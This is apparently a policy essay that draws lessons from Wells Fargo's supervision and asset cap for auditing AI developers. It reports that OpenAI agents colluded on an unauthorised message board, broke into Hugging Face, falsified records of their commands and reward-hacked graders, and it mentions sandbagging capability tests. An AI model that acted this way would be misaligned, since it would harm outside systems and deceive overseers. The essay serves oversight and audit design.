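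| Company's control | Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised the absence of a veto, which is a real gain for the public. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead stressed the power to redact, which reduces that gain. The size of the reduction became clear in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers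 go faster.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence means, which is better than taking Anthropic's. It would be better still if a government agency could read the full version, as OCC officials can read an examiner's confidential findings.

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say that it declined. A formal attestation makes the company answerable for a statement that a manager might otherwise make in passing and later deny. But the most useful thing an employee can tell an evaluator may be that the official account is wrong, and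 a company is unlikely to attest to that. Apollo would then need documents or logs to prove it.

### What METR learned at OpenAI

The fullest outside investigation so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. They read messages the agents had sent one another and used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

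They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In its own account, OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a main cause of the breach, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with how the test was scored. METR concluded that the agents were trying mostly to understand the automated scorer, and less to steal answers. To prevent a repeat, a developer would need to know which explanation was right, because removing the answers from the internet would not stop agents that were trying to understand the scorer.

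The investigation also shows how much an auditor's findings depend on who selects the evidence. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The larger set changed parts of METR's account. METR had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had been directing hundreds of others.

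To test whether the records were complete, METR then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but that it could see only a bit over 90% because most transcripts were missing small parts. Bank examiners could have done something similar by choosing employees who had left the Community Bank and checking whether the bank's complaint files explained why.

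In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record to show a different command from the one they ran. The examples METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better forgeries. METR also had too much text to read, so it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. These copies made mistakes, and METR noticed that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Someone repeating the exercise could at least use another company's model for part of it.

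The agreed scope left out several of the most important questions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board, which OpenAI dates to 12 May, as well as the probing of Hugging Face and the attack on RubyGems that outsiders uncovered in September. METR also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation worked. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run such models and analyse their training data.

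METR's check did not cover OpenAI's account of its own conduct. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the significance of what an internal team had seen in May. It also says that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI consulted outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and both statements may well be true. But like Tolstedt's statement in 2010, they are explanations by the people responsible for why a warning did not lead to action. An overseer should ask to see the messages and rerun the monitors.

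### Keeping evaluators independent

METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. OCC examiners can also be tempted to go easy on a bank to preserve good relations, but the bank cannot refuse to let them back in.

Gyges's main argument against METR as a check on Anthropic is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

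Money is less of a problem for METR than these ties. METR took no fee from OpenAI for the investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. It is a non-profit and in August 2026 reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. This arrangement meets Rosenbacke and colleagues' condition that the company should not pay its checker, but not their other condition, that the company should have no authority over the checker's work.

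Formal rules on conflicts of interest have gaps too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, because its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of future access. Offers in this field can be very large. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

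Bank supervisors have dealt with capture for much longer, and not always well. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2019 that the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture in its supervision of large banks. The usual remedies are to rotate examiners, make them wait before joining a firm they have examined, and have colleagues from elsewhere review their work.

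The evidence for rotation is fairly good. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 paper by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Alternation exposed this difference, although state examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. In a study of Chinese company audits, also from 2014, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that auditors demanded more corrections in both the year before and the year after a compulsory change of lead partner. The increase beforehand suggests that people work harder when they know a successor will see their files.

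Waiting periods have weaker support. US law bars a bank's senior examiner from taking a job at that bank for a year after leaving the agency. But Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced regulators' careers and found that more of them left for private employers in periods of intense enforcement. This suggests banks hire examiners more for their knowledge than to reward leniency. A waiting period could still remove the worst temptations, but AI evaluators would probably need to be paid for the year, and some good candidates would refuse the job.

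An experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, gives the strongest evidence for changing who pays auditors and who checks their work. Factories there normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it does not show how much the repeat measurements achieved alone, and pollution is far easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

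A version for AI developers would be fairly cheap to try. The six companies in the White House Accord, which must hire auditors by the end of the year, could pay into a common fund, and an outside party could assign the auditors and move them after a year or two. There are so few qualified evaluators that METR and Apollo might just swap companies. The new team would need time to learn how the company works, so one or two people from the old team should stay on through the change.

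### How to tell whether an audit tests anything

An audit is informative only if the company could have failed it. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies do not yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

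Cotra is right about the largest claims, but an auditor can already test some of developers' smaller ones. OpenAI says it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation runs where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. An auditor could pick 59 of these runs at random and check each for a monitoring record. If all 59 had one, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of runs lacked one. OpenAI also expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and the auditor could use timestamps to check whether they do. The auditor should then read some runs that raised no alert, because a monitor can cover every run and still miss problems.

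Someone should also test the auditors, which could be done by planting known incidents in the logs without telling the auditor where they are. METR has run a similar exercise on OpenAI's monitors to see what they would miss. If an auditor finds 18 of 20 planted incidents, that is some evidence of its skill, though real incidents may be harder to find than invented ones.

Another method is to have two teams search the same logs separately. Suppose that one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all the incidents, which puts the total near 30. Together the teams found 25, so about 5 remain. This assumes that the teams tend to miss different incidents. If both use the same AI model to read the transcripts, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too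 low.

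## Can inspectors see what staff and models are rewarded for?

An auditor can confirm that a company's records are accurate without knowing why its staff behave as they do. At Wells Fargo, the reasons were the sales goals, the rankings and the pay plan. In 2013 the bank gave OCC examiners a slide presentation on how it paid branch staff. The examiners looked through it and raised no objection.

### What Wells Fargo rewarded

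The fullest account of the incentives is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors produced with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. Each year Tolstedt and her head of planning and finance set sales goals for the Community Bank, usually higher than the previous year's. People at the bank called these "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them.

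Managers passed the goals down to regions, branches and individual bankers. "Motivator" reports, some of them daily, ranked districts against one another, and staff could check their own scorecards at any time. Each January the bank raised its daily targets for a campaign called Jump into January, and some bankers held back accounts in December so that they would count in the new year. Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that nobody used, so staff had to open even more of them to show growth.

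Bonuses came in tiers. In early 2012, a banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for making about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for making 13. These sums are small, which fits the cap of 10% to 20% that Tolstedt had described to examiners.

But the cap did not reduce bankers' fear of losing their jobs. Suppose a banker earned $40,000 a year and would need six months to find a similar job. If missing the targets raised the chance of dismissal by 15 percentage points, the expected loss would be 15% of six months' pay ($20,000), or $3,000. Increasing sales from nine a day to 13 would add only $2,200 a year to the banker's bonus, so the risk of dismissal would be the stronger incentive.

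The salary and the risk in this example are invented. The directors could not establish how many people lost their jobs for missing goals, but witnesses said that it happened and that many staff feared it. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales, so even a correct answer about pay in January 2010 would soon have been out of date.

The law firm Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 files on Wells Fargo staff who had resigned or been fired over sales misconduct. They often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. The lawyers did not choose the files at random, and someone caught cheating would rather blame a manager than admit to wanting money, but Wells Fargo's directors thought their other evidence supported this account.

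*One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) called the inquiry independent in name only. An adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who ran it. That gives readers more reason to doubt the directors' conclusions about the board than their findings about the branches.

The bank tried to reward quality as well as volume, but a second measure helps only if staff cannot fake it as easily as the first. From 2010, district managers risked losing pay if customers put money into fewer than 85% of new accounts. Some staff then moved the money themselves, a practice called "simulated funding". To avoid poor survey scores, one branch manager and her staff replaced at least 192 real phone numbers in the records with false ones.

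In a 2004 email, Tolstedt wrote that a bank that paid its bankers on daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

### The pay reviews that shrank

The OCC planned to examine these incentives more than once. Its strategy for fiscal year 2011 included a 66-day examination of pay below executive level, beginning in July. Examiners planned to review how the bank designed, approved and monitored its bonus schemes, perhaps by surveying staff across the company. OCC managers then postponed the examination, cut it to 20 days and changed its focus to how well the bank's internal auditors covered pay. According to the OCC's own reviewers, the letter that followed contained no conclusions about pay.

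The agency knew that incentives could undermine controls. Treasury OIG recorded that in December 2012 the agency issued an MRA telling Wells Fargo to give the people responsible for its financial models suitable incentives to manage the risks. Nobody applied the same idea to the people selling accounts.

The fiscal year 2013 plan again included sampling incentive pay, but examiners again did not do it. That year's examination of the Community Bank was supposed to cover the cross-selling strategy and bonus structure, but the team did only what it called a high-level review.

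In a letter dated 7 January 2014, examiners told the bank that they had found no feature of the pay programme that would encourage "aggressive or egregious sales practices". The letter admitted how shallow the review had been, but it was still worse than saying nothing, because managers could now cite it to anyone who questioned the programme. The programme paid more for 13 sales a day than for nine, and the examiners could have asked the fairly obvious question of how the bank knew that customers wanted all 13.

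Examiners came closer to the problem in July 2014, when they issued an MRA because too few people had lost any bonus for managing risk badly, given how much had gone wrong at the bank. A bank report from that February had listed sales violations in the Community Bank among the matters to monitor when setting pay, but the OCC's letter named no particular failure.

The bank made no deductions for sales misconduct that year. When it finally made some in early 2016, they were between 1% and 3% of the affected managers' incentive pay. After the scandal broke, the board cancelled or took back more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders.

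The OCC's reviewers conceded that examiners had little guidance on sales incentives. Wells Fargo's directors found that the Community Bank division designed and reviewed its own pay plans, with limited involvement from head office.

### Why paying for one task can starve another

Economists had described this problem long before the scandal. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker try harder at it. It also discourages work on the other tasks, because the worker could spend that time earning the bonus. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

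A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose that a banker works eight hours a day, spending *s* hours selling and *c* hours making sure that customers understand and want what they buy. The bank can count sales but cannot see the checking. It needs both, and the day's work is worth 10 × *s* × *c* dollars to it in the long run. The banker takes some pride in checking, worth 8*c* − *c*² dollars, which is highest at four hours. If the bank pays a bonus of *b* dollars for each hour of selling, the banker chooses *c* to maximise

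*b*(8 − *c*) + 8*c* − *c*².

The best choice is *c* = 4 − *b*/2, so every extra $2 of bonus takes an hour away from checking:

| Bonus per hour of selling | Hours selling | Hours checking | Value to the bank, before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $160 |
| $2 | 5 | 3 | $150 |
| $4 | 6 | 2 | $120 |
| $6 | 7 | 1 | $70 |
| $8 | 8 | 0 | $0 |

Sales double between the first row and the last. A manager who saw only the sales figures would think the bonus was working and raise it again.

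This case leaves out the main benefit of bonuses, that people may work harder overall. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that even with that benefit, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. Their result holds if the unmeasured task is essential, workers do not mind how they divide their time, and they will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

The *b* in the formula stands for whatever the banker gains from another sale, including money, a higher ranking or a safer job. Tolstedt's cap limited only one part of *b*.

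Besides cutting the bonus, an employer can restrict what staff do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom describe as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to measure. It can also split the job, giving the easily measured work to one person and the rest to another. Or it can find a way to measure the neglected task. Wells Fargo eventually did this by emailing customers after each new account to confirm that they had authorised it.

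### Incentives for people at AI developers

Staff at an AI developer face a similar choice between launching on time and testing for another month. If they delay, everyone can see that they missed the launch date but not any accident the extra testing prevented.

Equity is the best-documented incentive. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) cited, and a share listing could make thousands of its staff multimillionaires. Meta has offered packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and a month later *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a public company worth $1 trillion.

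Shares can encourage care as well as haste, because a disaster could make them worthless. But shareholders do not bear most of the harm a disaster does to other people. Suppose releasing a model early would raise the share price by 20% if no accident happened, but carried a 5% chance of an accident that wiped the company out. On average, the shares would be worth 14% more (0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14). An employee who thought only about money would favour the early release, however much the accident would hurt everyone else.

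Fear of dismissal probably weighs less on a leading AI researcher than it did on a bank teller, since rivals are eager to hire. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI also stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares, when the usual wait in the industry was a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* explains that the company wanted staff to worry less about losing their jobs before the shares arrived. The change could help new employees object to a launch as much as try a bold idea, but someone with several years of shares still to come has much more to lose if dismissed.

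Less is public about how safety staff fare. OpenAI announced one-time awards for about a third of its workforce in August 2025, the day before it launched GPT-5. *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025) lists safety among the teams that qualified. Sam Altman gave competition for staff as the reason, so the awards were not necessarily a reward for the launch. The announcement does not show whether safety researchers received as much as their colleagues. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI suggests that safety researchers' standing also depends on resources.

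These reports give totals and headline offers. They do not show what a manager writes in a promotion review, whether meeting a launch date counts towards a bonus, or what happened to people who asked for a delay. US securities law requires publicly listed companies to disclose what they pay their top executives, but not how they promote engineers. An inspector would have to get most of this information from the companies.

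It is a little clearer who has the power to delay work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In August it was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It said its safety work had brought significant costs and delays. This is some evidence that its leaders will give up speed, but the new rules concern training and testing and don't cover who may delay a product.

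Anthropic's founders hold most of the formal control over the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to help choose its directors. People whose wealth depends on the share price could therefore overrule a body that is supposed to consider the public interest.

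Some employees speak out despite financial incentives to stay quiet. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their own companies. In November, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) relayed Axios's finding, from more than two dozen anonymous interviews, that employees at both companies had begun to suspect their leaders were too intent on winning the race to care about safety. Anonymous interviews cannot show how common this suspicion is, but an inspector with access to the whole staff could find out.

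### When a model earns a score

Developers set incentives for their models too, though of a different kind. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores each of the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader counts correct answers and ignores how the model got them, cheating scores as well as honest work. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. OpenAI gives an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

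Newer models cheat in more complicated ways. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that helped produce the main model in the Hugging Face breach, it found that complex cheating had become more common as the run went on. Training had reinforced the behaviour, much as Wells Fargo promoted bankers for sales that nobody had checked. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to what the model did later.

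Unreachable targets seem to have made matters worse, as they did at the bank. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test the agents were taking. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI is now making wider use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. These graders will also need watching, since a model could learn to call any hard task broken.

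Models differ from bankers in how they respond when the reward changes. A banker wants the money or the job, knows roughly what the pay plan rewards, and can stop cheating when the plan changes. A model's reward is only a number the developer uses to adjust it, and the habits it forms may persist where they are not rewarded. Most of the agents in the July breach already had the answer they needed, but many kept attacking on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it. An inspector who read only the grader's code would not have predicted this.

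A developer can, however, rerun a model under different conditions, which no bank can do with its staff. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, its tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's view that restrictions can replace incentives. The result does not show that the tendency has gone, and OpenAI had not applied those protections to the test where the breach began.

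### What to ask for, and how to test it

An inspector should ask for the records of actual decisions as well as the policy, since Wells Fargo's policy looked harmless on a slide. For an AI developer, a first list might be:

| What to ask for | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for promotion and bonuses, with the files behind recent decisions | Read 60 files chosen at random, and count how many credit a launch and how many credit finding a fault |
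| The names of everyone who formally asked for a delay in the past two years | Compare their later pay, promotions and departures with those of colleagues at the same level |
| Planned and actual release dates, with the reason for each change | See whether safety tests became shorter as a date approached |
| Pay, staff numbers and computing power for safety and product teams | Use payroll and usage records instead of budgets |
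| The graders used in training | Have people read a random sample of the highest-scoring attempts and look for cheating |
| Changes made to graders after cheating came to light | Retest the model on new tasks, including some that have no solution |

Small numbers will limit the comparison between people who asked for delays and other staff. Suppose that a company promotes 30% of staff at a certain level each year, but promoted only 2 of the 20 who had asked for a delay. Luck alone would produce a result that low less than 4% of the time. If only five people had asked and none was promoted, luck alone would produce that result about one time in six, and the inspector would have to read the five files closely instead.

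Inspectors should also run their own staff surveys, as the OCC considered doing in 2011. Wells Fargo surveyed its own staff, and the directors found that the encouraging overall scores had helped hide the problem. A question about general satisfaction would probably fail in the same way at an AI developer. A better question would be whether a manager has ever told the respondent to cut a test short to meet a deadline.

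### Is pay any business of an inspector's?

Companies will say that inspectors should not judge how they reward staff. Few inspectors have had to recruit a machine-learning researcher, and a developer that weakened its incentives might lose good people, including safety researchers, to a rival. Wells Fargo's directors wrote that there is nothing necessarily wrong with sales goals.

An inspector can read a pay plan without rewriting it. If a team earns more for launching on time than for finding a fault that causes a delay, the inspector can report this and let the company choose the remedy. The company might change the bonus, or give the launch decision to someone who doesn't receive the bonus. The OCC took roughly this approach in its 2014 MRA. It told the bank to balance risk and reward better but didn't set anyone's salary.

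I would worry more about a bad review than an intrusive one.

 

Examiners had barely looked at the pay plan approved in the January 2014 letter, and an AI overseer with too few staff could easily approve one with as little scrutiny. The overseer should thoroughly examine the incentives of a few teams each year and state which teams' incentives it has not examined.

It is not yet known whether such reviews prevent harm, but Wells Fargo's figures suggest that easing the goals helped. The share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the goals became harder to meet. The bank lowered its goals modestly for 2013 and again for 2014, and by 2016 the share was above 95%. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 958 in early 2016.

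But the newspaper articles and closer monitoring of staff came in the same period, so nobody can tell how much the lower goals achieved alone. The bank also paused some of its monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014, which may have temporarily reduced the number of allegations. The figures are evidence about incentives rather than inspectors, because no examiner's review of its pay plan prompted the bank to lower the goals.

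An overseer could get better evidence of whether its reviews of incentives work by staggering them. There are too few large AI developers to compare with one another, but each has many teams. The overseer could randomly choose which teams to review this year and which to review next year, then compare how often each group skipped a planned safety test before a launch. It should count skipped tests from test records, because a review might make staff report more problems without changing how many there are.

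The experiment is easier with models. A developer could train two copies of a small model on the same tasks, one with the original grader and one with a grader revised after a review, and count how often each copy cheated on new tasks. If both cheated equally often, the revision would not have reduced cheating in that model. Larger models may find ways to cheat that small ones cannot, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison on larger models before relying on a good result.

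## When should an overseer limit a company's growth?

A company can put off fixing a fault for years after its overseer has described it in writing. By early 2018 Wells Fargo had paid $185 million in penalties over the fake accounts and replaced its chief executive. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises the holding company, still found the company's controls inadequate, and on 2 February it ordered the company to stop growing.

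### The order of February 2018

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) explains that the Fed acted because Wells Fargo had followed "a business strategy that emphasized sales and growth" without building the controls a company of its size needed. The Fed had pointed out some of these weaknesses before, but the company had not fully corrected them. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) adds that serious problems had not reached the directors as they should have. Every director had to sign the order, and the company was to replace four of them within the year.

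The Fed set the ceiling at Wells Fargo's total assets on 31 December 2017, about $1.95 trillion. A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made and the cash and securities it holds. Starting at the end of June 2018, the Fed compared the company's average assets over two quarters with the ceiling. The company could therefore exceed the ceiling for a few days if customers deposited a lot of money, but it could not comply by shrinking for one day at the end of a quarter. It could continue every kind of business it already did, including taking deposits and making loans.

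Within 60 days the company had to submit two plans. One covered how the directors would oversee the managers, including how they would tie pay to risk control and how warnings would be collected, combined and passed on. The other covered how the company would control legal and operational risks, including tests of whether each business followed the rules. Outside experts acceptable to the Fed would then review the work by 30 September 2018. The Fed would lift the cap once the company had carried out the plans and the Fed was satisfied with this review. The rest of the order would stay in force until a second review had assessed whether the improvements worked and would last. If progress was too slow, the Fed could add further restrictions.

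Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements. It expected the cap to reduce that year's profit by $300 million to $400 million, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). That was less than 2% of the roughly $22 billion it had earned in 2017.

The work took more than seven years. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* took effect on 30 May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced it four days later and said that officials had studied the outside reviews and assessed the company themselves. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the cease and desist order.

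### How much growth the company lost

One way to estimate the lost growth is to ask how large Wells Fargo would have become if it had grown as fast as a rival. By their published accounts, the three other largest US banks grew at very different rates between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024:

| Rival | Assets, end of 2017 | Assets, end of 2024 | Growth | Wells Fargo's assets at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
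| JPMorgan Chase | $2.53 trillion | $4.00 trillion | 58% | $3.1 trillion |
| Bank of America | $2.28 trillion | $3.26 trillion | 43% | $2.8 trillion |
| Citigroup | $1.84 trillion | $2.35 trillion | 28% | $2.5 trillion |

Wells Fargo (2025) reported actual assets of about $1.9 trillion. The shortfall is about $900 billion using Bank of America as the benchmark, and about $1.2 trillion and $600 billion using the other two banks.

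All three figures are probably too high as estimates of the cap's effect. Some customers would have left after the scandal anyway. Rivals' growth also includes business that Wells Fargo turned away, and JPMorgan's includes most of First Republic, which it bought when that bank failed in 2023. But the cap did hold Wells Fargo back, as shown by the assets of about $2.1 trillion that Wells Fargo (2026) reported only nine months after the Fed removed it.

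The profit Wells Fargo lost depends on what the extra assets would have earned. If every extra $100 of assets had earned 50 cents a year, an extra $900 billion would have added $4.5 billion to annual profit by the end of 2024. That is more than ten times the cost the company expected in the first year, so the annual cost rose the longer the company took to finish the repairs.

### Whether the cap forced the repair

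Wells Fargo eventually repaired its controls to the Fed's satisfaction, and even the asset cap's disappointed supporters give the cap some of the credit. In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters called it "a valuable tool to focus the firm's leadership". Regulators closed seven formal orders against the company between 2019 and January 2025. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credited focused managers, strong board oversight and strict supervision.

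The timing makes it harder to tell how much the cap contributed. When Wells Fargo (2022) announced a settlement with the CFPB over car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, it said that the agency had recognised faster repairs since 2020. By then the cap had been in place for two years, but Charles Scharf had been chief executive for only months. The new leader may have mattered more than the cap, or the cap may have helped persuade the board that it needed a new leader.

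The company also kept getting into trouble while the cap was in force. Warren and Waters, who wanted the Fed to restore the cap or lower it, list several cases:

- During the pandemic the bank paused the mortgage payments of as many as 1,600 customers without their consent.
- In September 2024 the OCC ordered it to correct its controls against money laundering.
- In December 2024 the CFPB sued it and two other banks over fraud on the payment service Zelle, though the agency dropped the case the following March.
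- In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined its advisory business $35 million for neglecting clients' interests.

The mortgage cases are the most worrying, because staff were again acting on customers' accounts without permission. Some of the other violations may have begun before 2018, and more thorough checks would have uncovered old ones. Warren and Waters also cite a survey in which 84% of branch workers worried about pressure from sales goals. A union-backed group ran the survey, and staff with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but sales pressure is the problem the cap was supposed to fix.

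Nobody knows how long the repairs would have taken without a growth cap. The closest comparison is the OCC's March 2010 demand for a working complaint system, which the bank had still not fully met seven years later. That demand was far narrower than the Fed's, and the bank lost nothing by delaying. The record is therefore consistent with the view that a cap makes a company finish a large repair, but it doesn't suggest that a cap makes the company finish quickly or stops other misconduct in the meantime.

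### Why a blunt limit can work

A growth cap suits a company whose managers have lost the overseer's trust. Fed officials could enforce the cap on Wells Fargo by comparing the bank's total assets with the limit, without judging whether its culture had improved or its managers were sincere. The bank already reported its total assets every quarter and paid accountants to audit the figure. Managers had misled examiners about sales practices in 2015, but hiding $100 billion of assets would have been much harder.

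A cap also makes delay unprofitable. Suppose a repair costs $2 billion and the company can earn 5% a year on money it has not yet spent. Under an MRA with no penalty, the company gains $100 million for each year it delays. A cap that costs it $350 million a year, the midpoint of Wells Fargo's first estimate, turns that gain into a $250 million loss. A single $350 million fine would cost the company as much in the first year, but after paying it, the company would again profit from waiting.

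A growth cap also shifts the burden of proof. Until 2018, examiners had to show that something was wrong before Wells Fargo had to act, but under the cap the bank had to show that it had fixed its problems. The regulator must still decide whether to trust the company, because lifting a cap takes as much judgement as any other examination. A regulator who accepts a polished presentation at that stage repeats the mistake that the OCC made in 2014 over branch pay.

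### What a cap can damage

A cap on a company's total size restricts sound business as well as bad. In April 2020 the US government asked banks to make emergency loans to small firms. Price reported for Reuters that Wells Fargo had stopped at $10 billion of applications because of its cap. Three days after the bank announced this, the Federal Reserve agreed not to count the emergency loans toward the cap. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* required the company to give its fees from those loans to the Treasury or to a non-profit that helped small businesses. The Federal Reserve (2020) pointed out that the cap had never forbidden the loans, since the company could have shrunk other parts of its business to make room. The exception is a good model for future ones because it helped borrowers without rewarding the bank.

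A growth limit can also fail to restrict the business that caused the trouble. Wells Fargo planned to cut corporate deposits and trading assets so that its core businesses could keep growing. This meant the branches, where staff had faked the accounts, could expand while departments that had done nothing wrong shrank. In early 2022 the finance chief said that the cap was restricting deposits but not loans, according to Visbanking's *Wells Fargo regulatory burden eased as 2015 consent order is terminated*.

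When a capped company turns customers away, they go to its competitors, which may be less safe. Suppose one AI developer's agents cause 2 incidents per million hours of work and a competitor's cause 6. If a cap on the first developer sends 10 million hours of work to the competitor, there will be 40 more incidents in total. An overseer should compare developers before capping one of them, and should be ready to cap the competitor as well.

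Officials may also find a cap too severe to use. The Fed acted almost 17 months after the public penalties of September 2016, and when it lifted the cap, Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) still called it an "unprecedented punishment". But the Fed's order was not a one-off, since the OCC also restricted TD Bank's growth in October 2024 over failures to control money laundering.

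The pressure not to act would be greater with an AI developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A capped developer might have to keep paying for chips it could not use, and its suppliers and lenders would lobby for an exception. Holding a company at its present size would at least be easier to defend than shutting part of it down.

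### What to limit at an AI developer

An AI developer has no single figure like a bank's total assets. An overseer could limit several things, and a determined company could get round each of them:

| What to limit | Main attraction | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Chips and electricity leave records | Find more efficient ways to train |
| Number of AI agents running at once | Close to the cause of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face | Give each agent more work |
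| Computing power for the company's own AI research | Slows the use of AI to build better AI | Label research as customer service |
| Customers | Easy to count, and costs the company money at once | Keep improving models in private |
| Measured capability | Closest to the danger itself | Train models to do badly on the tests |

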